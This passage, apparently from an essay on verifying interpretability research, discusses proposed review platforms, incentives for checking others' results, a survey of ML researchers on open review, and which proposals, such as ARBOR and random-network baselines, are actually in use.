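The last reply is only partly convincing, because Lan and colleagues' own sample guidelines include some for sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had moved from a top priority to a lower one by March 2025. The second and third replies make the guidelines easier to accept but also weaker. A minimum standard would catch a missing baseline, but it probably wouldn't have settled the dispute over group multiplication, where both sides had run careful experiments.

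A more basic difficulty is finding people to do the work. Checking somebody else's results brings little prestige, so Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, much as programmers build a reputation on GitHub. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed machine-learning researchers, 494 of whom answered an open question about reviewing. Enthusiastic support for open reviewing was the most common theme, with 80 answers, while 40 wanted better ways to hold reviewers accountable and 31 wanted better incentives. Respondents chose what to write about, so these numbers don't show how many would support a given reform, let alone review papers without being asked.

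### Which proposals are in use

Second Look is the only one of these proposals that an organisation is carrying out. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform has no active users yet, and plan to test the idea with surveys and workshops. The most similar project to theirs already running is ARBOR, from David Bau's laboratory, where people post questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results. ARBOR is for collaborative research rather than for checking finished claims.

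Bai and colleagues have released MechEvalAgent's code but report only their own evaluations. Comparisons with random networks are more common, because researchers had been making them for years before the dead-salmon paper, and Shi and colleagues' tests of circuits come close to what it recommends. But no major conference or journal appears to require interpretability papers to include a random-network comparison, pass an automated rerun or say which of Trott's five properties should carry over to other models.
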